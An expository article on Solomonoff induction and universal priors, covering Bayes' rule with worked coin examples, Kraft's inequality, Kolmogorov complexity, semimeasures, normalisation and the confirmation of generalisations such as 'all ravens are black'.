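# How Solomonoff induction and universal priors handle competing hypotheses

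## Sequence prediction, programs and Bayes' rule

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of how to predict from past observations. The observer's data form a string of bits, and every computer program that could have printed the string counts as a possible explanation. The forecast for the next bit averages what those programs print next, with more weight on shorter programs. Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009), one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, published the idea in 1964.

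Since Hume, philosophers have asked what could justify inferring unobserved cases from observed ones. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that Solomonoff's scheme essentially solves this problem. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, concludes that no prediction method can be universal, including Solomonoff's. Their disagreement depends on details of the scheme, which combines ordinary Bayesian probability with the theory of computation.

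### The prediction task

In sequence prediction, bits arrive one at a time, and before each one a predictor gives the probability that it will be a 1. Any kind of observation can be coded in bits, and Rathmanner and Hutter argue that classification and curve fitting also reduce to this task. For example, a table of mushrooms, with each description followed by a mark for edible or poisonous, becomes a sequence when written out row by row. Classifying a new mushroom then means predicting the mark that follows its description.

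Multiplying the successive forecasts gives a probability for every finite string. An assignment $\mu$ of probabilities to strings is a *measure* if the empty string has probability 1 and no probability disappears when a string grows by one bit:

$$\mu(x0) + \mu(x1) = \mu(x).$$

Here $x0$ means the string $x$ followed by a 0. The forecast of a 1 after $x$ is the ratio $\mu(x1)/\mu(x)$, so a measure and a complete set of forecasts carry the same information. In this setting, a hypothesis is such a measure or a program that computes it. A deterministic hypothesis puts all its probability on a single infinite sequence.

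### Bayes' rule with two coins

Suppose a coin is either fair or biased to land heads with probability 3/4, and that before any toss it seems four times as likely to be fair. The two hypotheses then have starting weights of 0.8 and 0.2, called the *prior*. The coin lands heads, heads, tails, heads, or 1101 if we write heads as 1 and tails as 0. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability it gave to this data, which is $(1/2)^4$ for the fair coin and $(3/4)^3 \times 1/4$ for the biased one. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and divides by the sum of these products to give the *posterior*.

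| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of 1101 | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.8 | 0.0625 | 0.0500 | 0.703 |
| Biased coin | 0.2 | 0.1055 | 0.0211 | 0.297 |

The two products add up to 0.0711. This is the probability of the data under the *mixture*, the average of the two hypotheses weighted by their priors. The mixture also gives a probability of heads on the next toss, which was 0.55 before the first toss and is 0.574 after the fourth.

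For two rivals it is often easier to work with odds, because the total then cancels:

$$\frac{P(\text{fair} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{biased} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{fair})}{P(\text{biased})} \times \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{fair})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{biased})}.$$

The prior odds of 4 to 1 shrink to *posterior odds* of about 2.4 to 1. If fifteen of the next twenty tosses come up heads, the odds reverse to about 5.8 to 1 in favor of the biased coin.

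*Log loss* scores a forecast by minus the logarithm (here in base 2) of the probability it gave to the bit that came. A forecast of 1/2 therefore has a loss of one bit whichever bit comes. A forecast made with full confidence has zero loss if it is right and infinite loss if it is wrong. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total loss on a string $x$ is $-\log \mu(x)$. On 1101, the total loss is 4 bits for the fair coin's forecasts, 3.25 for the biased coin's and 3.81 for the mixture's.

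*Regret* is one predictor's total loss minus another's. The mixture's regret is 0.57 bits relative to the biased coin and slightly negative relative to the fair coin, because the mixture had a lower loss than the fair coin. The two coins' losses differ by 0.75 bits, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio by which Bayes' rule multiplied the odds.

### The problem of the priors

The example assumed prior odds of 4 to 1. Bayes' rule needs a prior but does not provide one. On a view that Sterkenburg traces to Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage, nothing else provides one either, and rationality requires only that people hold coherent degrees of belief and update them on the evidence. On this view, the prior expresses assumptions about the world that nobody can justify absolutely, and no prior suits every circumstance.

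The choice matters most at the extreme. A hypothesis with prior zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, since the rule only multiplies.

Equal weights, a seemingly neutral choice, are impossible for an infinite list of hypotheses, because any positive number added to itself forever eventually passes one. For a finite list, the result depends on what one counts as a case. Rathmanner and Hutter consider a thousand draws, with replacement, from an urn of black and white balls. Someone might give equal weight to every possible number of black draws, from 0 to 1000, with all orders of a given number equally likely. After 999 black balls in a row, this person expects another with probability 1000/1001. Someone else might give equal weight to each of the $2^{1000}$ possible sequences. This person's forecast after the same 999 black balls is still 1/2, because under these weights the earlier draws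 give no information about the next one.

Solomonoff's approach joins two older maxims. The first, from Epicurus, is to keep every theory that fits the data. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that this is not enough on its own, because if all of those theories deserved equal belief, a watch would be useless. A watch that shows one o'clock fits the theory that it is one o'clock, but it also fits the theory that it is three and the watch is two hours slow, or that it is ten in the morning and a friend moved the hands as a joke.

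Occam's razor is the advice to keep the simplest theory that fits. Taken literally, it discards all other theories, and it doesn't define "simplest". The compromise is to give every theory a positive weight that decreases as its description gets longer. This requires a measure of description length that applies to any theory, and weights that sum to at most one even when there are infinitely many of them.

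### Machines that run other machines

Alan Turing's machine of 1936 is the standard model of a fixed procedure. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (Gács, 2021) defines it as a machine with a finite set of internal states and a fixed number of tapes divided into cells, with a head on each tape that reads one cell at a time. At each step, the current state and the symbols under the heads fully determine what the machine writes, where each head moves, one cell at a time, and which state comes next. According to the Church–Turing thesis, such machines can compute anything that a person could work out by a fixed procedure.

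A *universal* Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine. Given a description of a machine $T$ followed by an input, it prints whatever $T$ would print on that input. An ordinary computer does much the same when it runs a program.

The universal machine receives the description and the input as a single string of bits, so it has to find where the first ends and the second begins. Gács solves this by adding a marker after each bit of the description, 0 if more bits follow and 1 after the last, so that 101 becomes 100011. This doubles the length of the description.

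Program lengths are comparable once we fix one universal machine as the *reference machine*. Choosing a different machine would change the lengths by at most a constant.

### Why the weights add up

A set of bit strings is *prefix-free* if no string in it is the beginning of another. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the example of coding the numbers 1 to 4 as 0, 10, 110 and 111. The message 1421 becomes 0111100, and a reader going left to right can split it in only one way, without spaces or commas. Programs from a prefix-free set are *self-delimiting*, meaning the machine can detect the end of a program from the bits it has read, without an end-of-file mark.

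For such a set, L. G. Kraft's inequality of 1949 holds:

$$\sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(p)} \le 1,$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023) contains a short proof by intervals. Take the numbers between 0 and 1, written in binary. Those whose digits begin with 0 fill half the line, those that begin with 10 fill a quarter, and in general a string of length $\ell$ marks off an interval of width $2^{-\ell}$. Two intervals can overlap only if one string begins with the other, and a prefix-free set rules that out. The intervals therefore lie side by side on a line of length 1, and their widths cannot add up to more. For the four codewords above the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8, exactly 1.

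Without the restriction, the sum can diverge. If every bit string were a program, the two strings of length 1 would contribute 1 in total, the four strings of length 2 would contribute another 1, and so would the strings of every greater length. A set can satisfy the inequality without being prefix-free. For example, {0, 00} adds up to 3/4 even though 0 is a prefix of 00. But Grünwald and Vitányi state that for any list of lengths satisfying the inequality, there is some prefix-free code with those lengths. For lengths 1 and 2, one such code is {0, 10}.

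So $2^{-\ell(p)}$ can serve as a prior weight. Every program gets a positive weight, in line with Epicurus's principle of keeping all hypotheses that fit the data. Each extra bit of length halves the weight, in line with Occam's preference for simpler hypotheses. If the weights sum to less than one, the odds between any two programs are unaffected.

The same machinery gives a measure of simplicity. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that makes the reference machine $U$ print $x$ and halt:

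$$K(x) = \min\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}.$$

A thousand 9s in a row have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A typical thousand-digit number has no description much shorter than the number itself. Simple strings are rare because there are few short programs. Fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs are more than ten bits shorter than $n$, so such programs can produce fewer than one in a thousand binary strings of length $n$. Gács notes that the complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ of length $n$ never exceeds $n + 2\log n$ by more than a constant, since a program can contain the string and its length. No algorithm computes $K$ exactly, but an algorithm can compute upper bounds that converge to $K(x)$.

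### Programs that need not halt

$K$ suits finite objects, but a sequence of observations has no last member, so a program that accounts for it should be able to keep printing indefinitely. A *monotone* machine allows this. It has an input tape, an output tape and a work tape. It reads its input and writes its output in one direction only, so it cannot change a bit it has printed. If the input runs out, the machine waits and may print more when more input arrives, as *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes. It need not halt. A universal monotone machine can simulate every monotone machine, and from here on the reference machine is of this kind.

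Inputs to such a machine need not form a prefix-free set. If the input 01 already makes the machine print $x$, then so do 010 and 011, and adding up all their weights would count one program several times. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, avoids this by counting only inputs that stop producing $x$ when their last bit is removed. For any given $x$, these minimal inputs are prefix-free, so Kraft's inequality applies again. Their weights add up to the universal prior $M(x)$, which is the probability that the machine prints something beginning with $x$ when its input bits are chosen by coin tosses.

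It fails to be a measure, for a reason that a toy machine makes plain. Suppose that a first input bit of 0 makes the machine print 0s forever, that 10 makes it print 1s forever, and that 11 makes it print a single 1 and then nothing more. On random input the output begins with a 1 half the time. It begins with 11 a quarter of the time and with 10 never. The missing quarter belongs to the input that fell silent. An assignment that can lose probability in this way is a *semimeasure*. It satisfies

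$$\nu(x0) + \nu(x1) \le \nu(x),$$

and it gives the empty string at most 1. After a first 1, the toy machine's forecast is 1/2 for another 1, zero for a 0, and 1/2 for no further bit at all. *Normalisation* rescales the two next-bit probabilities so that they sum to one, and it would turn this forecast into certainty of another 1.

### Origins

Solomonoff wrote a first report on the theory in 1960 and published it in two parts in 1964. Andrei Kolmogorov in 1965 and Gregory Chaitin in 1969 independently proposed measuring complexity by the shortest program. Solomonoff's own presentation was not fully rigorous, and Sterkenburg credits Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin with the precise framework of 1970 and 1971, on which the theory now rests. Levin and Gács introduced the self-delimiting version of $K$ in 1974, as did Chaitin in 1975, according to *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part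 I* (2010). In 1978 Solomonoff published a theorem that guarantees the scheme's accuracy in the following sense. If a computable random process generates the data, the squared errors of the normalised forecasts have a finite expected sum over the whole infinite sequence.

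## How the universal prior weights programs

Written as a formula, the probability that the reference machine $U$ turns coin tosses into an output beginning with $x$ is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

Here $x*$ means any output that begins with $x$, and the sum runs over minimal programs only.

A second definition starts from Bayes' rule and takes a weighted mixture, like the one over the two coins, of every hypothesis whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below. It gives the same set of priors as the first definition, which uses only deterministic programs and random input.

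### Three programs and ten 1s

True program lengths are hard to find and differ between reference machines, so the lengths in this example are assumed. Program A is 10 bits long and prints 1 forever. Program B is 25 bits long and prints 1 a thousand times, then 0 forever. Program C is 5 bits long and copies whatever input follows it, so it needs one more bit for each observation. If the data are ten 1s, the three programs contribute as follows.

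| Program | What it prints | Bits needed for ten 1s | Contribution to $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 forever | 10 | $2^{-10} \approx 0.000977$ |
| B | 1 a thousand times, then 0 forever | 25 | $2^{-25} \approx 0.00000003$ |
| C | a copy of the remaining input | 5 + 10 = 15 | $2^{-15} \approx 0.0000305$ |

The contributions add up to about 0.00101. The full value of $M$ for ten 1s is larger because many other programs also begin by printing ten 1s. A contributes 32 times as much as C and 32,768 times as much as B. More 1s would widen the gap between A and C, but the gap between A and B would stay the same up to the thousandth 1.

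### Noise as input and noise as probability

C behaves like a fair coin, although the program itself contains nothing random. Under the first definition, the noise is extra program bits. C's five bits have 1,024 possible ten-bit continuations, and each makes a 15-bit program that prints a different string. Exactly one prints ten 1s, and its weight is $2^{-15}$. Under the second definition, the fair coin is a single hypothesis with a weight of $2^{-5}$, and the noise is expressed as a probability, so the likelihood of ten 1s is $2^{-10}$. The product is again $2^{-15}$.

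Lang explains in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* that running a random program is equivalent to drawing a probabilistic law from a prior and then drawing a history from that law.

A machine can imitate the biased coin, which lands heads with probability 3/4, by reading one bit and printing 1 if the bit is 1. If the bit is 0, the machine reads a second bit and copies it. It therefore prints 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. On this machine, eight minimal inputs, between 5 and 8 bits long, produce the data 1101. Their weights add up to 27/256, or about 0.1055, which is the biased coin's likelihood in Bayes' rule.

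No fixed number of input bits can give an output a probability of exactly 1/3. But the machine can treat its input as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, printing 1 as soon as the digits show that the number is below 1/3, and 0 as soon as they show that it is above. Only the digits of 1/3, 0.010101…, would keep it reading forever, and coin tosses produce those digits with probability zero. In *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*, the translation of his 1971 dissertation, Levin (2010) proved more generally that for every computable measure, some deterministic process turns fair coin tosses into outputs with exactly the required probabilities and, with probability 1, goes on printing forever.

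Machines that may stop producing output give a wider class. A semimeasure $\nu$ is *lower semicomputable* if a computer can produce increasing lower bounds on $\nu(x)$ that converge to the true value, without showing how close they are. Any monotone machine that takes coin tosses as input defines such a semimeasure. To approximate it, one runs all programs in parallel and adds a program's weight to the total for $x$ when its output begins with $x$.

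*A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability* (Sterkenburg, 2015) proves the converse, building on Levin's proof. Given rising lower bounds for a semimeasure $\nu$, the construction assigns input strings to outputs in stages. Whenever the latest bound on $\nu(x)$ exceeds the total weight of the inputs that already lead to $x$, it assigns more inputs to $x$, taking them from those that so far lead only to $x$ without its last bit. The semimeasure inequality $\nu(x0) + \nu(x1) \le \nu(x)$ ensures that enough inputs are available in the long run. Since the bounds never fall, the construction never has to undo an assignment. This matters because a monotone machine cannot erase what it has printed.

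### The prior as a mixture

A computer can list all monotone machines by listing their descriptions. This also gives a list $\nu_1, \nu_2, \dots$ of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, with repetitions. A *universal mixture* is a weighted average over the whole list:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x), \qquad w_i > 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i \le 1,$$

where a computable function supplies the weights. Some presentations relax this last condition. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, uses $w_i = 2^{-K(i)}$, where $K(i)$ is the complexity of the number $i$. A computer can approximate these weights only from below. Lang notes a sense in which they are the best choice: up to a constant factor, they are at least as large as any other lower semicomputable weights on the same list.

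Textbooks had long treated $M$ and $\xi$ as interchangeable because each is at least a constant fraction of the other. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that the prior $M$ of every universal machine is a universal mixture, and that every universal mixture is the prior $M$ of some universal machine. The only exception is the empty string, to which $M$ gives 1 and $\xi$ gives less.

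One direction is a matter of sorting the sum. A universal machine first reads a self-delimiting code $I(i)$ for some machine $T_i$ and then imitates $T_i$ on the remaining input $p$. The weight of the whole program is therefore $2^{-\ell(I(i))}$ times $2^{-\ell(p)}$. If we group the programs by the machine they call on, we get

$$M(x) = \sum_i 2^{-\ell(I(i))}\,\nu_i(x),$$

where $\nu_i(x)$ is the probability that $T_i$, running on coin tosses, prints something that begins with $x$. The codes are prefix-free, so by Kraft's inequality their weights sum to at most 1. In the toy example, C's five bits are such a code, and $2^{-5}$ is the weight of the fair coin.

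The proof of the other direction builds a machine from the weights. A weight of 3/8 equals 1/4 + 1/8, so a hypothesis with that weight receives two codewords, one of 2 bits and one of 3. If the weights sum to at most 1, a constructive version of Kraft's inequality supplies codewords of the required lengths one after another, none of which is a prefix of another. The new machine reads a codeword and then runs the corresponding $T_i$ on the rest of the input. This machine is universal, and its prior is the mixture. The construction works even if a computer can only approximate the weights from below, and the sorting argument then yields computable weights for the same prior. Requiring computable weights, as Sterkenburg does, therefore excludes no priors.

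Sterkenburg combines these results into a representation theorem that gives a third description of the same class. The input can come from any computable measure, not only a fair coin, as long as the measure gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability and gives every machine's code a positive probability. For example, if the input coin lands 1 three-quarters of the time, a program of ten 1s has a weight of 0.056 and a program of ten 0s has a weight of about one in a million, although both have the same length. Yet any prior that arises in this way is also the prior $M$ of some other universal machine with a fair coin. Whether weighting by length still supports Occam's razor is disputed.

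### Programs with the same output

The sum in $M$ runs over programs, so the weights of programs that print the same thing are added together. If forty 13-bit programs besides A also print 1 forever, some through roundabout loops and some with an instruction that has no effect, each has an eighth of A's weight, but together they have five times as much. The total weight, including A's, is 0.0059, as much as a single program of about 7.4 bits would have. A hypothesis can therefore have a high weight because it has one short description or a great many longer ones.

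For finite strings, pooling changes little. Hutter notes that $M(x)$ equals $2^{-K(x)}$ up to a factor that depends on the complexity of the string's length. A closer comparison is between $-\log M(x)$ and the length of the shortest program whose output begins with $x$. According to Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Gács showed in 1983 that no constant bounds the gap between them. The best lower bound known to Leike, which Day proved in 2011, grows only like the logarithm of the logarithm of the string's length. For a million bits, that is between 4 and 5, ignoring constants.

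Pooling is harder for whole hypotheses. No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they define the same probabilities, so nobody can list all the programs behind a hypothesis. Lang therefore thinks a hypothesis's pooled weight is probably not even lower semicomputable. This difficulty doesn't arise for $M$, because approximating $M(x)$ only requires checking which programs have printed $x$ so far.

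$M$ also does not determine the weights of individual hypotheses. Lang gives an example with three machines, and the fair coin is another. The coin is an equal mixture of two other hypotheses, one that always starts with a 1 and then tosses a fair coin, and one that always starts with a 0 and does the same. If we take away C's weight of $2^{-5}$ and give $2^{-6}$ more to each of these two, every string keeps the same probability, so every forecast stays the same. The prior probability of "the data come from a fair coin" therefore depends on which hypotheses and weights one uses to write $M$ as a mixture.

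### Dominance

None of the terms in the mixture is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them:

$$M(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x) \;\ge\; w_j\,\nu_j(x) \quad \text{for every } j \text{ and every } x \text{ of at least one bit}.$$

This property is called *dominance*. The constant $w_j$ may be tiny, but it does not depend on the data. In the toy example, the fair coin has a weight of at least $2^{-5}$, so $M$ gives every string at least 1/32 of the probability the fair coin gives it. $M$'s total log loss therefore never exceeds the coin's by more than 5 bits, however long the sequence is. Because of A, $M$ gives every run of 1s a probability of at least $2^{-10}$.

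Hutter points out that dominance is easy to achieve, since a mixture over any countable class of hypotheses dominates every member of the class. The lower semicomputable semimeasures are unusual because their mixture also belongs to the class. A diagonal argument shows that this is not true of the computable measures. Every universal prior is one of the hypotheses in every other universal prior, so any two dominate each other.

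### How much probability leaks

$M$ loses probability to programs that fall silent. Wood and colleagues show that it does so after every string, and they give a lower bound on the loss. Take any program whose output begins with $x$, and let $n$ be the length of $x$. Now put in front of it an instruction to run the program until $n$ bits are out and then stop. The instruction costs a fixed number of bits plus the $K(n)$ bits needed to specify $n$. Doing this to every program that produces $x$ gives a set of programs that fall silent right after $x$, and hence

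$$\frac{M(x) - M(x0) - M(x1)}{M(x)} \;\ge\; c\,2^{-K(n)}$$

for some constant $c > 0$. The bound is highest at lengths that have short descriptions. It is higher after exactly a million observations, for example, than after a typical seven-digit number of them.

With this bound, Wood and colleagues prove that some dominant semimeasures are not universal priors. They start with any lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others, halve its values on strings of two or more bits, and set its values on the strings 0 and 1 to 1/2 each. The result still dominates all the others, with constants half as large. But its values on 0 and 1 sum to 1, while those of every universal prior sum to less than 1. The class of dominant semimeasures is therefore strictly larger than the class of universal priors. The standard proofs that $M$'s forecasts converge use only dominance, and Wood and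 colleagues leave open whether the other properties of universal priors help with prediction.

The missing probability has no obvious interpretation. Lang compares it to the possibility that the universe ends at any moment. Sterkenburg sees a tension in such readings, because the theory's claim to generality rests on the idea that bits can encode any observation, which would include the end of the universe. He regards semimeasures mainly as a formal device for obtaining a class that contains its own mixture. He allows a more natural reading, in which a monotone machine with random input actually generates the data. But then the observations may stop, and the task is no longer to predict an endless sequence.

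### Normalisation and the measure mixture

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, write Solomonoff's normalisation as

$$M_{\text{norm}}(x1) = M_{\text{norm}}(x)\,\frac{M(x1)}{M(x0)+M(x1)},$$

and likewise for 0, starting from 1 for the empty string. This keeps the ratio of the two forecasts. Since $M(x0)+M(x1)$ is never more than $M(x)$, each step gives $M_{\text{norm}}$ at least as large a factor as $M$ gets. So $M_{\text{norm}}(x) \ge M(x)$ for every string, and dominance carries over.

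The *measure mixture*, which Gács introduced in 1983, removes the silent programs altogether. It counts only the probability that remains after $x$ when one looks ever further ahead:

$$\overline{M}(x) = \lim_{n\to\infty} \sum_{|y|=n} M(xy).$$

A program that stops producing output after $k$ bits contributes nothing to this sum once the strings $xy$ are longer than $k$ bits. The remaining total for the empty string is less than 1, and dividing $\overline{M}$ by it gives a measure.

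An example with four programs shows the difference. Alongside A, B and C, it includes a 12-bit program D that prints ten 1s and then nothing, and it ignores all other programs. After ten 1s, the unnormalised forecast is 0.793 for another 1, 0.012 for a 0 and 0.195 for no further output. Normalisation changes this to 0.985 for a 1 and 0.015 for a 0. The measure mixture gives the same forecast, because it excludes D from the start and A, B and C never stop printing. The two repairs differ after nine 1s, when D still predicts one more 1. Normalisation counts D's weight towards that prediction and gives a 1 probability 0.976, while the measure mixture gives it 0.971.

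Both repairs make the prior harder to compute. A computer can approximate $M$ from below. Leike and Hutter show that $M_{\text{norm}}$ is only limit computable, which means that a computer's approximations eventually converge to the right value but may rise and fall along the way. For some reference machines, the measure mixture is not even limit computable. Calculating it requires knowing which programs will keep printing forever, and running them for a finite time is not enough to find out.

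Normalisation can also change which regularities the forecasts reflect. In some sequences, every second bit repeats the bit before it, while the other bits follow no computable rule. Leike cites a 2011 result by Lattimore and colleagues that $M_{\text{norm}}$'s forecasts for the repeated bits converge to certainty. For some such sequences, $M$'s forecasts for those bits do not converge to certainty.

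Sterkenburg asks why someone who accepts a limit-computable prior such as $M_{\text{norm}}$ would not instead take a mixture over all limit-computable measures. Such a mixture would cover a wider range of hypotheses and would not need semimeasures. But it would not be limit computable itself, since Hutter shows that no limit-computable semimeasure dominates all limit-computable measures.

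## What counts as a hypothesis, and what does not

A hypothesis in Solomonoff's theory must assign a probability to every finite string of observations, which is far more than people usually require of a hypothesis.

Suppose the observations come from a black-and-white camera with 100 by 100 pixels, so that each frame adds 10,000 bits to the data. A hypothesis about these data gives a probability for the first pixel of the first frame, for the second pixel given the first, and so on through every pixel of every later frame. Rathmanner and Hutter call such a hypothesis complete. A rule that gives probabilities for only some pixels is incomplete. "A swan will land on the lake tomorrow" is not a hypothesis about these data, because it gives no probability for any particular pixel. A complete hypothesis can still be very uncertain. For example, the fair-coin hypothesis is complete because it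 gives every pixel a probability of 1/2 of being black, whatever came before.

A program that halts gives no forecasts after its last output bit, so it does not count as a hypothesis, although informal accounts sometimes define hypotheses that way. A hypothesis can assign probabilities to many sequences instead of predicting a single one, as the hypothesis that a coin is fair does.

### The argument from "X or Y"

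A common objection is that a prior based on length contradicts the laws of probability. It appears in *Understanding and justifying Solomonoff induction*, an online dialogue between a sceptic and a defender of the theory.

1. The longer a hypothesis is, the lower its prior probability.
2. If X and Y are hypotheses, then "X or Y" is a hypothesis too.
3. "X or Y" is longer than X, because it contains X.
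4. Therefore "X or Y" is less probable than X.
5. But "X or Y" is true whenever X is true, so it cannot be less probable than X.

The argument uses "hypothesis" in two senses. The length penalty in step 1 applies to programs. Step 5 is a law about *statements*, which are claims that are true of some observation sequences and false of others. We can represent a statement by the set of sequences of which it is true. Its probability is the total weight of the programs whose output belongs to that set, and does not depend on how many words the statement contains. A set that contains another has at least as much probability, as step 5 requires.

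The objection does work against a cruder version of Occam's razor that penalises longer sentences. "All ravens are black" and "nothing that is not black is a raven" are true in the same circumstances, so they must have the same probability, although one is longer. Adding an alternative to a sentence with "or" makes it longer but never less probable. A prior that always gives longer sentences less probability is therefore incoherent.

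In the dialogue, the defender replies that hypotheses are programs, so it makes no sense to say "F or G" as the sceptic does. This reply is correct but incomplete, because "or" has at least three sensible meanings here. Let X be program A, which is 10 bits long and prints 1 forever, and let Y be a 12-bit program that prints 1 and 0 alternately. As before, the lengths are assumed.

| Meaning of "X or Y" | When it is true | Prior |
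|---|---|---|
| A set of sequences | The data are 1111… or 1010… | More than 0.00122 |
| A set of programs | X or Y itself produces the data | $2^{-10} + 2^{-12} \approx 0.00122$ |
| A coin-toss program | One longer program produces the data, after tossing a coin to choose between X and Y | $2^{-30} \approx 0.0000000009$ |

The set of sequences has the highest probability because it also includes the weight of every other program that prints either sequence. This probability depends only on $M$, whereas the probability of a set of probabilistic hypotheses also depends on how one writes $M$ as a mixture.

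A set of hypotheses also has no likelihood of its own. Rathmanner and Hutter's example is the claim that a coin lands heads between 50% and 75% of the time. Each exact value in that range gives the data a probability, but the range as a whole does not until someone assigns weights to the values inside it. The same is true of "the coin is fair or biased" in the earlier two-coin example. The likelihood of heads, heads, tails, heads is 0.071 with prior weights of 0.8 for fair and 0.2 for biased, and 0.084 with equal weights.

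The coin-toss program is a hypothesis in the full sense. Suppose it needs 8 bits of instructions besides the 22 bits of X and Y. It reads one more random bit to choose between running X and Y, so it gives each of the two sequences a probability of 1/2. It has far less weight than X because it is longer. There is no contradiction in this, because X does not imply that the coin-toss program produced the data. The program is a rival of X. If the data begin with 11, the two make the same forecasts from then on, but X has about two million times as much weight.

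Bayes' rule requires the hypotheses on its list to be mutually exclusive (Hutter 2007, *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*), which here means that at most one of them is the true source of the data. X and the coin-toss program meet this condition even though they can print the same thing. The statement "X or Y" cannot have a separate entry on the list alongside X, because it is true whenever X is.

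### "And", "not" and black swans

For statements, "and" means the intersection of two sets. "There are never two 0s in a row" and "there are never three 1s in a row" are both true of 1010…. Their conjunction is no more probable than either statement alone. "Every second bit is 1" and "every third bit is 0" contradict each other at the sixth bit, so their conjunction has probability zero.

If two deterministic programs each predict the whole sequence, joining them with "and" adds no predictions. If their outputs differ anywhere, they cannot both be right. The defender in the dialogue describes a joint hypothesis as a program that does what both F and G do. This is possible if F and G handle different parts of the data. For example, F might compute the odd-numbered bits and G the even-numbered ones. The joint program then contains both, plus an instruction to alternate between them.

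"There are no black swans" is a statement too. Suppose each observation is a white swan, a black swan or a duck. The statement is true of every sequence without a black swan, and its probability is the total weight of all programs that never print one. Some of these programs print white swans forever, some alternate white swans and ducks, and some choose between the two at random. A program can contain a rule against black swans, but it needs further instructions to make forecasts, because the rule doesn't determine how often ducks appear.

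### Why Laplace's rule never confirms a generalisation

The statement "all ravens are black" is a hard test for a prior. One white raven would refute it, but no finite number of black ravens can prove it. Even so, scientists strongly believe some generalisations after seeing a tiny fraction of the cases.

Laplace's rule of succession is the classical way to predict repeated trials. It follows from Bayes' rule if the trials are independent and the unknown proportion $\theta$ of successes is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. After $s$ successes in $n$ trials, the probability of another success is

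$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

Write 1 for a black raven. The rule gives the first raven a probability of 1/2 of being black, the second 2/3, the third 3/4, and so on, so the probability of $n$ black ravens in a row is $1/(n+1)$. The probability of $k$ more after the first $n$ is therefore

$$P(1^k \mid 1^n) = \frac{n+1}{n+k+1}.$$

Under Laplace's rule, after 1,000 black ravens, the next ten will all be black with probability 0.99. But however many black ravens we have seen, the probability that the next $k$ will all be black goes to zero as $k$ grows without limit. The rule therefore gives "all 1s forever", where 1 stands for a black raven, probability zero at the start and after any amount of evidence. The claim that $\theta$, the chance that each raven is black, is exactly 1 also stays at probability zero, because a prior spread evenly over a continuous range gives no probability to a single point.

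Hutter shows that assuming a finite population does not help much. If there are a million ravens and the first thousand are black, the rule gives only about one chance in a thousand that all of them are. After the same thousand ravens, the weaker claim that at least 99% of an infinite population is black has probability 0.99996. Some statisticians might be content with such claims, but Rathmanner and Hutter object that the prior is still unreasonable because it implies certainty that not all ravens are black.

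One fix is to put half of the prior on $\theta = 1$ and spread the other half evenly. After $n$ black ravens, the probability that all future ones are black is then $(n+1)/(n+2)$, or 0.99 after a hundred. The probability that the next raven is not black falls to $1/(n+2)^2$, compared with $1/(n+2)$ under Laplace's rule. A single white raven rules out $\theta = 1$, and the forecasts then follow Laplace's rule again.

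Other values besides $\theta = 1$ also deserve a positive weight, such as 1/2 for a fair coin and 1/6 for the chance of a six on a fair die. A prior cannot give every real number a positive weight, because there are uncountably many of them. Hutter instead gives positive weight to every computable value, with simpler values getting more. There are only countably many computable values, and they include every value that anyone is likely to propose.

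The universal prior $M$ goes further, since it does not assume independent trials. In the earlier example with programs A, B and C, program A alone gives "all 1s forever" a prior of $2^{-10}$, or about 0.001. If we ignore all other programs, this rises to 0.970 after ten 1s and 0.99994 after twenty. For the full prior, the probability of "all 1s forever" after $n$ 1s is

$$\frac{M(1^\infty)}{M(1^n)},$$

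where $M(1^\infty)$ is the probability that the machine prints 1s forever. As $n$ grows, $M(1^n)$ decreases towards $M(1^\infty)$, which is positive because of A, so the ratio tends to 1.

A similar result holds for ravens mixed with other objects. If a computable probabilistic process generates the observations and never produces a non-black raven, the probability that $M$ gives to "all ravens are black" tends to 1 with probability 1. Rathmanner and Hutter emphasise that this result does not assume random sampling.

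However, the approach to certainty is extremely slow. Program B prints a thousand 1s and then only 0s. A slightly longer program could print $10^{1000000}$ 1s before switching to 0s, because that number has a very short description, and no feasible amount of data would rule this program out. Leike and Hutter (2015) conclude in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* that the remaining doubt shrinks more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero.

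### When a black raven lowers the probability

*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) listed the zero-prior problem and a related paradox about ravens among the open questions in Solomonoff's theory, and acknowledged that working through them might "discover some catch". The paradox, due to Carl Hempel, starts from *Nicod's criterion*, the principle that observing an F that is also a G raises the probability of "all Fs are Gs". A green apple is neither black nor a raven, so by this principle it supports "all non-black things are non-ravens". That statement is equivalent to "all ravens are black", so the apple supports "all ravens are black" too. The standard Bayesian response, as Leike describes it, accepts this conclusion but holds that the support is tiny, since non-black objects vastly outnumber ravens.

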